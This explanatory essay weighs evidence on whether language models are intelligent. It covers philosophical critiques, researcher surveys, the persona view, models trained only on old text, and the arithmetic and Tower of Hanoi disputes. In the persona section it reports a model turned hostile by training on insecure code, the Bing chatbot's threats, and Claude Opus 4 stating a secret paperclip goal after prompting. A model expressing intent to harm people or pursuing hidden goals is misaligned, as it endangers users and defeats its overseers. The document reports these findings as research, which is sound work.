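They also use economic evidence, including 2023 analyses that found AI could perform few workplace tasks reliably, and an estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The 2023 analyses are too old to be strong evidence about the models of 2026. The productivity estimate depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do, just as a country full of intelligent people would have low productivity if they were unemployed.

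### A system built to produce the signs

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that it is circular to build a system to produce certain signs of thought and then use the same signs to evaluate it. Turing proposed conversation as a sign of thought before anyone had built a machine to produce it. Engineers have since optimised language models to produce text that resembles human writing. In his view, it would be more accurate to say that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law.

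The argument is very strong against the Turing test. Pre-training rewards a model for matching human text, so human-seeming text shows little more than that the training worked. The argument is weaker against the expert tier. Schools also train students for the kind of exam they will sit, and the results are still informative if the questions are new and correct answers are hard to fake. Salvaggio more or less concedes this for programming, where code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

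Salvaggio's objection is strongest between these cases, where the text is supposed to convey something that a program can't check. He gives the example of consoling a lonely person, who may feel better, but he thinks this comes from what they project onto the words. Law is another such case. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, said researchers have found that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. His explanation is that judges often rely on policy or politics but leave this out of their written opinions, which the models train on. Someone asked whether that shows ignorance instead of a lack of intelligence. This seems the right question, because a brilliant student who had read only the opinions would make the same mistake.

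### Gold, pyrite and stage magic

The philosopher Edward Feser denies that better evidence could help the claim. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) first objects to the definition of intelligence behind it. He argues that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are tasks that require intelligence. He also calls it too broad because it doesn't separate intelligence from imitation. A miner can't prove he has found gold by defining gold as a yellow metal, since pyrite is also yellow and looks metallic. Feser's third objection is that the definition lists what follows from intelligence, such as mathematical ability, instead of saying what intelligence is. He holds that intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

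The circularity charge is fair, although a list of examples can be useful without being a strict definition. The comparison with pyrite is less damaging than it looks, because miners can tell pyrite from gold with further tests, such as density. Anyone who compares models to pyrite should be able to name a test of intelligence that the models would fail.

Feser thinks no such test is necessary. He compares AI to the stage magicians Penn and Teller. However good the trick, the audience knows it isn't real magic because the methods are ordinary. In the same way, he says, computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meaning, so better performance is only a better simulation. He describes this as a conceptual point and denies that the two sides are offering rival explanations of the evidence.

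But with stage magic, people know both how the trick works and what real magic would have to do differently, and they know neither for language models. Engineers know how they trained a model, but Johnson quotes Bergen as saying that "we do not understand why we were successful". Neurons also respond to physical signals, and a reader of Feser's blog asked how people come to grasp meaning if physical signals are all that reach them from others. Feser would answer with his wider theory of human nature, so his argument against AI is only as strong as that theory. Without it, the analogy assumes that a brain can produce real intelligence by ordinary physical means and a computer can't.

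### One system and several definitions

The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports very different verdicts from three prominent people in the industry in 2026. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, believes AGI is possible within five years, so he evidently thinks it hasn't arrived. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, suggests that current language models aren't intelligent at all, because a system shows intelligence by solving new problems without prior training. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, says he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years ago, but he thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and to produce real breakthroughs.

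Vinyals's remark counts somewhat against the charge that people have weakened the term to fit the models. His own standard, at least, rose as the models improved.

R&D World reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer he was "70 to 80% there" and expects AGI within a couple of years. He expects it to be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI already exists, defining it as an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

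Much of this dispute is about what "human-level intelligence" means. A hypothetical model might win olympiad gold, write working software and draft sound contracts, but learn nothing from its work. After a hundred days in an accounts department, it would still misfile the same kind of invoice that it misfiled on the first day. People could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the model qualifies.

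| Standard | Does the imaginary model count as AGI? |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: breadth and depth comparable to clear human cases | Probably yes |
| Vinyals: also learns from experience and makes real breakthroughs | No |
| Brockman: can do almost any intellectual task at a computer | Not if many routine tasks defeat it |
| Huang: creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars | Only if one of its apps takes off |

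The first verdict is only probable because critics could say that a person who never learned anything wouldn't be a clear case of general intelligence. On the other side, David Duffy, writing on Daily Nous, compared models to patients with memory disorders and said such deficits don't mean that someone lacks general intelligence.

People can agree about what this model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, and no experiment would settle that disagreement. Other questions have answers that don't depend on how AGI is defined, such as whether the model would file the invoices correctly if the scaffold gave it notes on past mistakes, whether it could solve a problem unlike anything in its training data, and whether a larger model trained in the same way would stop making the mistake.

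Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against ranking AI on a single scale from less to more intelligent, because its abilities are likely to be very uneven. On that view, "human-level" is a poor description even if every result in the Nature commentary is correct.

### What researchers said in surveys

Researchers' opinions depend heavily on the question. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT. It reports the answers of 327 respondents who had written at least two recent papers for the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible. They split almost exactly in half on whether some text-only model could, with enough data and computing power, come to understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Because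 the statement is about what some model could do, respondents could agree with it without believing that the models of 2022 understood anything.

In the same survey, a large majority disagreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, given the resources that could exist this century. Yet a narrow majority agreed that recent large models were significant steps toward AGI. These answers are compatible because a method can be a significant step toward AGI without being enough to reach it.

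In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked more directly, "Do you agree that current LLM-based systems are intelligent?" They collected complete responses from 303 people in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. About 29% agreed, and about 40% said the same of future systems based on similar technology. More than 80% counted generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as criteria of intelligence, and for each criterion, between 54% and 59% said that current systems lacked it. About 56% of students called the systems intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers said they weren't. The respondents chose to take part and most worked at universities in Europe and North America, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

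Whether scaling will be enough is "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence put a version of that question to 475 AI researchers for a report published in 2025. According to Futurism's *Tip the Scales*, 76% thought that "scaling up" current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. How to interpret this result depends on what respondents counted as "current approaches", because developers now rely far more on reinforcement learning, which a researcher could reasonably call either more scaling or a new method. All these surveys also came before models reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad in July 2025, so they can't show what researchers thought of the evidence in the commentary.

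## What each view predicts, and which observations could tell them apart

Bender and the Nature commentary disagree about how much a model understands. The role-play view is about whose beliefs and feelings a model's text expresses, since a calm novelist can write a terrified narrator.

### Models as players of characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) is the standard statement of the view. It considers a chatbot built on a base model, which has had only pre-training. Before the user's first message, the software inserts a hidden passage that introduces a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model continues the text, and the most plausible continuation is whatever such an assistant would write. Each new message adds to the context, so a user can change the character without intending to. After Microsoft put a chatbot into its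 Bing search engine in February 2023, users reported that it made threats and declared its love. The paper points out that the training text is full of rejected lovers and of machines that attack people to protect themselves. A conversation that starts to resemble such a story will lead the model to play the matching character.

They took the idea partly from a 2022 essay by Janus, a pseudonymous writer who compared language models to the laws of physics. A model determines how a text unfolds, whoever is speaking in it, much as physics determines how events unfold. In a story from the essay, retold on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a user asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer and got a smart one. According to Janus, the model was completing a text both times, but only the second text had a clever character.

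The game of twenty questions can test this view. A human player picks an object and sticks to it. Shanahan and colleagues say that a chatbot instead gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever choosing an object, so if the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different one. Suppose four objects still fit and the model would name each with probability 0.25. Two reveals from the same point would then match only a quarter of the time, whereas those of a player who had chosen an object would always match. The paper adds that a model could keep its answer consistent by writing the object in a hidden note.

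Regenerating a reply also helps to distinguish kinds of false statements. A model that is making something up gives a different answer each time. A model playing an honest character with outdated information keeps giving the same wrong answer. For example, if its training text ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, it will keep saying that France are the football world champions. A model playing a dishonest car dealer may also repeat itself, but it will mislead one buyer about the car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows. Someone can detect this deception by playing both buyers and comparing the replies.

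The paper concludes that there is no true voice behind the characters and that "it is role-play all the way down". Even if this is right, an agent that can send email or move money can still do harm, and a victim loses the same amount whether or not the agent was playing a part. The three researchers restrict their account to base models and say it is unclear how well it holds after reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily.

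Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, extend the account to such models in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their view, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and the later stages, together called post-training, select and refine one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's summary describes the Assistant as "pure roleplay" before post-training and as a more tailored roleplay afterwards.

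Their best evidence comes from training models on narrow tasks. A model trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks also began to express a desire to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that a programmer who slips in flaws unasked is probably malicious, while one who does it on request is following instructions, so the two kinds of training select different characters. This explanation fits the results well, but it was offered after they were known. A defender of the autocomplete view could say that bad code and hostile talk occur together on the web. The two explanations are hard to separate because the model would have learned its malicious characters from the same web pages.

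Another of their experiments challenges the idea that nothing lies behind the characters. They wrote a user's message telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water supply if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result. The model was continuing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences should have been irrelevant, but it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the message, its base model typically gave heads and tails about equal probability. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against treating a post-trained model as a pure predictor, but they think the Assistant's traits may simply carry over into other text.

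The role-play view can be combined with either of its rivals, since a model could play characters with or without understanding anything. Its supporters disagree about how to talk about models. Shanahan and colleagues offer role-play as a way to avoid treating chatbots as people. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to reason about the Assistant's beliefs and goals much as one would about a person's, because the model uses a representation of that character's psychology to generate what comes next.

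### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation favours a view only if that view made it more probable than its rivals did. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. For two views $A$ and $B$ that can't both be true, and leaving any others aside, the probability of $A$ after an observation $E$ is:

$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(E \mid A)\,P(A) + P(E \mid B)\,P(B)}$$

Let $A$ be the AGI view, $B$ the autocomplete view, and $E$ the observation. Then $P(A)$ is the probability someone assigned to $A$ before seeing $E$, and $P(E \mid A)$ is the probability of $E$ if $A$ is true. Suppose each view has a prior probability of 0.5. All the numbers in this example are invented.

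Suppose an agent posts "I am conscious". People constantly describe their inner lives in the text that models learn from, so suppose also that the post has probability 0.9 on both views. A reader who gave each view a probability of 0.5 beforehand should still do so afterwards, however striking the post is, because 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.5.

Suppose agents on a forum adopt a peer's correction about something absent from their training text, such as last week's change to a piece of software, and apply it in later work. If the two views start out equally likely, and this behavior has probability 0.6 on the AGI view and 0.1 on the autocomplete view, then observing it raises the probability of the AGI view from 0.5 to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 0.86. If the agents ignore the correction, which has probability 0.4 on the AGI view and 0.9 on the autocomplete view, the probability of the AGI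 view falls to about 0.31.

An agent that only repeats the correction two lines later has done what any good text predictor would do, so this behavior is likely under both views and barely helps to tell them apart. If a model writes something startling in one post out of 1,000, the chance of at least one such post among 10,000 is above 99.99%, so a screenshot chosen because it is startling is very weak evidence. A thousand agents that run on the same model also don't provide a thousand independent observations.

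The role-play view is compatible with both other views, so applying the rule requires comparing it with its denial, the claim that a model's statements about itself report the model's own states.

### Predictions about problems, mechanisms and networks

In the table, predictions marked "stated" are ones a proponent has made or clearly argued for, and the rest are inferences from each position. All the predictions about agent social networks, where many agents read and answer one another's messages, are inferences. The autocomplete column covers the claim that models lack understanding and so will fail somewhere. It leaves out Bender's later position with Inie, which does not predict failure.

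| Observation | Autocomplete view | AGI view | Role-play view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded problems | Scores drop when familiar wording disappears | Scores barely change | Answers change if the wording suggests a different speaker (stated) |
| Longer problems | Sharp failure beyond lengths common in training | Gradual decline, which notes and tools reduce | No clear prediction |
| Problems new to everyone | Failure on a sensitive enough test (stated) | Frequent success (stated) | Success within the underlying model's limits (stated) |
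| Internal mechanisms | Word associations without a model of the world (stated) | World models and general methods | Representations of characters, reused from pre-training (stated) |
| Networks: topics of posts | Themes common in human forums and fiction | The same themes, plus problems from the agents' own work | Themes that suit an AI talking to other AIs |
| Networks: mutual influence | Agents echo wording while it is in the context | Agents change how they do later tasks | Agents take on the tone and part that a thread invites |
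| Networks: lasting relationships | None beyond the text in the context | Ties that affect later choices, if agents have memory | Declared friendships that disappear when the context changes |
| Networks: new conventions | Copies of human conventions | New ones that solve the agents' own problems | Rituals and slang like those in stories about machines |
| Networks: division of labour | Agents announce roles but don't coordinate | Agents divide work and the group achieves more | Roles follow the description each agent received |
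| Networks: after humans stop prompting | Repetition or aimless drift | Work continues on goals people have already set | The current part continues until the context changes |

The topics of agents' posts are the least useful of these, because every view makes talk of machine consciousness likely, including the talk that helped make the agent forum Moltbook famous. Agents' influence on each other is more useful because researchers can compare what an agent does before and after it reads a message, and can withhold the message from similar agents as a control.

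The scaffold complicates the other comparisons. An agent without stored notes can't maintain a friendship, however intelligent its model is, so the absence of friendships would be about equally likely under all three views. Division of labour is informative only if nobody assigned the roles. An agent that keeps posting after its owner has left may be doing so only because the scaffold's timer prompts it. A better test would be to leave the timer running, remove any instruction about what to do, and see whether the agents finish something useful.

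### How each view can absorb a surprise

Defenders of the autocomplete view can always widen the meaning of "pattern". If a model multiplies two numbers it has never seen together, they can say it learned the pattern of long multiplication. That is true, but a child who learns long multiplication has learned the same pattern. Once "pattern" includes any rule that produces correct answers in new cases, pattern matching is no longer an alternative to reasoning.

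The word "general" is just as flexible. In an interview that CMSWire published, Hassabis says he means general learning, the ability to acquire new knowledge in any domain. A model that can't retain what it learns on the job fails that standard but may still pass the Nature commentary's. A defender of the AGI view can also call any failure a quirk, on the grounds that people have blind spots too.

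The role-play view can also explain away contrary evidence, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. Models make mistakes that no person would, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The researchers compare this to a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. The line would count against their account only if it served some purpose besides portraying the character, such as carrying a coded message. They attribute the models' strange errors to limited ability, which is plausible for arithmetic. But if every inhuman act is a human-like character badly played, nothing could count against the view.

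Under Bayes' rule, this flexibility limits how much support a view can gain from any one result, because the probabilities it gives to all possible outcomes must add up to 1. Suppose one view gives success on a new kind of problem a probability of 0.9, and its rival gives it 0.5. If the two views start out equally likely, a success raises the probability of the first view to about 0.64, and a failure lowers it to about 0.17. A supporter who decides what "pattern" meant only after seeing the result is trying to avoid the risk of that drop, so their view shouldn't gain the extra support from a success.

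Only the role-play camp has said fairly directly what would count against its view. Marks and colleagues say that evidence against their account would include assistants behaving in ways "extremely different from how real humans, fictional characters, or other personas would behave". They think the account may describe assistants less well as developers do more reinforcement learning, although they didn't notice this happening in 2025, when such training grew substantially.

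Bender and Koller's remark about translation without paired texts comes closest to stating what would count against the autocomplete view, but they immediately offered a way around it. It would be fair to expect proponents of that view to give up their claim about process if models solve problems new to everyone about as reliably as familiar ones of equal difficulty, and researchers can find the method inside the network. Defenders of the AGI view should give up their view if models keep failing at intellectual tasks that almost any adult can do, even with suitable notes and tools, though neither camp has agreed to these conditions.

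### Models trained only on old text

Developers can make sure a problem is new to a model by training it only on text written before anyone had solved the problem. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis proposes an "Einstein test", in which developers train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He says a system that succeeded would be AGI.

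Success would be very strong evidence for the AGI view, but failure would be very weak evidence against it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of success is 0.05 on the AGI view and 0.001 on the autocomplete view. Success would raise the probability of the AGI view from 0.5 to about 0.98, while failure would lower it only to about 0.49. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, and the Nature commentary explicitly doesn't require revolutionary discoveries. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests an easier version, which would give a model a recent discovery that it shouldn't know about yet and check whether it starts asking the right questions.

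Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested whether models trained on such old text could write Python programs after seeing a few examples, though they shouldn't know about digital computers. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. The models did far worse than models trained on the web, but improved slowly as they got larger. Every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to an example.

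In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoding line and changed a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It might, but a model that made that change by luck in 3% of attempts would have about a 95% chance of making it at least once in 100 attempts. Much better evidence would be how often the model made the right change and how often it made equally small wrong ones.

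Keeping later knowledge out of a model trained only on text from before a cutoff date is difficult. Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction", yet they report that some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany got into theirs. A modern introduction to an old book or a wrong date in a catalogue can let such facts in. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events, since a correct answer about anything after the cutoff suggests that later text got in. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, warn that telling a modern model to forget later knowledge doesn't reliably remove it, and that the cutoff must hold in the finished system as well as in the base model.

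Failures are hard to interpret as well. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but trained it on web text. The twin did better on average, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. They suspect that errors in scanned text explain part of the rest. In their tests, models trained on raw machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. The supply of historical text is also limited. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, whereas Meta used about 15 trillion for LLaMA-3.

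A model's written answers may also understate what it has learned. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write the answers. A historical model that fails to write out a theory might therefore still assign the correct theory a higher probability than its rivals, and researchers could check this.

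More training can improve a model's writing, but it can also give the model hints. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model built on text from before 1900. Its developer then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about observations that the physics of the time couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect. Someone who knew twentieth-century physics had already picked out these puzzles, whereas Einstein had to work out which ones mattered.

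A model trained on old text could test the role-play view more easily, because the test needs no scientific breakthrough. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model continued that its goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. If such behaviour comes from characters in the training text, a model trained without those stories should produce it much less often. Text from before 1931 contains few of them, although robots revolt in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* Talkie's base model would suit this test better than its conversational version, because the developers used Claude models to judge the conversational version's replies and to hold practice conversations with it.

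## The Tower of Hanoi dispute: reasoning or pattern matching

Training a model on old text can ensure that it hasn't seen the answers, but it is much easier to take a familiar problem and change the details. Researchers at Apple did this in 2024 with school arithmetic, and in 2025 they tested models on puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. These two studies supplied some of the best-known evidence for the autocomplete view. The models tested are now old, and their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but people still disagree about how to interpret such failures.

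### School arithmetic with the details changed

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Because it is public, models may have been trained on its test questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the test questions into templates, which keep the steps of the solution but leave the names and numbers blank. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the resulting questions to 25 models. They also wrote harder versions. For example, they added a cheaper rate after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10 to a question about the price of a phone call.

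In another version, they inserted a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models:

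| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it (Google) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct (Meta) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

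Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models look for similar problems in their training data and copy the steps. In school problems, a phrase like "but five of them" usually introduces something to subtract, so the models subtract. The models also tended to multiply when they saw the word "discount", whatever the context. When the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the remark, several of the stronger models didn't improve, though some weaker ones improved a lot.

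The results for new names and numbers don't support this explanation very well. GPT-4o's score barely changed, as one would expect if it was working the problems out. Gemma's fell by about eight points, and it may have memorised some of the originals. But a score on 100 questions also varies by chance. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each question independently, its scores on different sets will have a standard deviation of about 4 points. Gemma's scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 3.0, so chance alone could explain their spread.

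Desi Ivanova and two co-authors made a statistical objection of this sort in 2025, arguing that several of the differences were not significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a question will solve every version of it, so the score shouldn't vary at all when only the names change. That seems too strict, since people also make careless mistakes on easy sums.

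The irrelevant remarks are much better evidence, because adding them lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and Phi-3-mini's by 67. Some of the questions were ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably leave out the donated items. Others were clear. When a question gave current prices, mentioned that they had been 10% lower last year and asked what Liam should pay now, o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

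Slips in calculation don't explain the low scores on the harder questions either. When Gemma answered the versions with two extra conditions, 97.1% of the equations it wrote were arithmetically correct. At that rate it would get five equations in a row right about 86% of the time, but it solved only 42% of the questions, so it must often have written equations that didn't fit the question.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

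Several of the same researchers took a different approach in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems that they could make harder without changing the rules. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests, partly because people had done better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while models had done worse. This suggests that the older questions had leaked into the training data. They chose four puzzles:

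- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** A row has $n$ red checkers, an empty space and $n$ blue checkers, and the two colours must change places by sliding and jumping forward. This takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
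- **River Crossing.** Several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order and may move only the top block of a stack.

A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The researchers compared models that write a long chain of thought with closely related models that don't, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" switched on and off. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

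On the smallest puzzles, the models without a long chain of thought matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were clearly ahead on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, every model scored zero or close to it. Claude with thinking was almost perfect at five disks, which take 31 moves, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

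The researchers then put a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. To move $n$ disks, the solver moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the $n-1$ on top of it, using the same procedure for each smaller stack. The models still failed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because following a procedure should take less work than discovering one. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

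The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and a model that already knows the procedure gains nothing from being given it again. The researchers tried to answer this objection by also giving models a procedure for Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But that procedure consists only of trying legal moves and going back after a dead end, so the models still had to search for the solution. The experiments show that the models were bad at carrying out long procedures, but not that they failed to understand them.

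### Which objections hold

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argued that the experiments' design had caused the collapse. Lawsen credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

One of its objections was plainly correct. In the original River Crossing tests, models scored zero on cases with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, even though those cases have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from their revised paper, but pointed out that the models had mostly failed at three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

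*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) reports a partial replication with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that used only solvable cases. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few valid solutions exist. The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and nobody is separated from their own agent. Still, the routine takes 99 crossings one way and 98 back, so the model could write nearly 200 correct moves when each followed an easy pattern.

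Lawsen also blamed limits on output length. A Twitter user had repeated the Tower of Hanoi test and got an answer that broke off with "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need 40,950 tokens and 13 need 81,910, so answers for 13 or more disks exceed the 64,000-token limit. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early anyway. This doesn't fit the illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues report, which are mistakes regardless of the answer's length. With ten disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 100 of 1,023.

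Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the same objection by asking for a few moves at a time, with each request starting from where the last one ended. Gemini still failed at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did even worse and often moved disks back and forth without breaking any rule. Shortening the answers evidently wasn't enough to prevent failure, although all 255 moves still had to be right.

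Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam. The comparison is fair if the exam tests whether someone can carry out the steps, but it works less well against Lawsen's point, because a student who can write a correct integration program from scratch knows how to integrate. But the models might have recalled the program from their training data, where it is very common. Their success therefore shows that they had the procedure in some usable form, but it is weak evidence that they could have worked it out.

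### How small errors become a collapse

Even a very reliable solver will fail on a long puzzle if one mistake ruins the answer. If every move is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of completing $n$ disks is

$$P(\text{solved}) = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

With $p = 0.999$, the solver completes eight disks 0.999²⁵⁵ ≈ 77% of the time, ten disks 0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36% of the time, and twelve disks less than 2% of the time. A graph of these scores would look as if the solver had suddenly lost the ability to reason, even though the solver itself hasn't changed.

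This explains why all-or-nothing scores can be misleading, but a constant error rate doesn't fit the results. If a solver made a mistake on one move in 1,000, it would have only about a 10% chance of a mistake in the first 100 moves. Claude's first mistake at ten disks typically came around move 100, which suggests an error rate closer to 1%. But at that rate it would have solved only 73% of the five-disk puzzles, and it solved almost all of them. With twelve disks, it sometimes failed before move 50. Mistakes therefore seem to become more frequent as the puzzle grows.

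Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. To produce each token, a model has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter, such as the current position of a disk. It does this slightly inaccurately. In a long list of very similar tokens, the small errors tend to push in the same direction and build up, until the total crosses a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. With some further assumptions, this gives the probability $a$ that the whole answer is correct:

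$$a = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the task, $r$ measures the noise, and $q$ is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ its incomplete version. For $q = 2$, the formula reduces to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. The table compares a constant error rate with this formula, using an invented value of $r = 0.0001$:

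| Disks | Moves | Constant error rate of 0.1% | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 14% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 1% |

The last column looks much more like the Apple researchers' results, with almost perfect scores on small puzzles and then a steep fall. In their tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at nine disks.

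Raju and Netrapalli tested the idea with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including a version of the Tower of Hanoi. They always used ten disks and varied the length of the answer by asking for only the first $c$ moves. They shuffled the labels on the disks so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution, and supplied a rule for choosing which disk to move. The solver writes the move number in binary and counts from the right to the first 1, and that count gives the disk's rank by size, starting from the smallest. Move 12, for example, is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy collapsed in the same way on long answers, and the curve fitted their formula.

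They conclude that small random errors had accumulated, not that the models' reasoning had failed. One result outside the Tower of Hanoi supports this. When they told Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat numbers as polynomials, which attaches a label to each digit's place, it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Such labels should help a model that loses its place more than one that doesn't know how to multiply.

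The formula's good fit doesn't establish how errors build up, because it fits about as well if the errors are assumed to be independent of each other. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the researchers imposed a particular method. They suspect that the model had been switching methods depending on the length of the numbers, which someone who had mastered addition would not normally do. Another reason for caution is that Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models tested.

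Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out unlucky random draws by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. Errors inside the network could still have caused the collapse, because a model that gives an illegal move the highest probability will then choose it every time.

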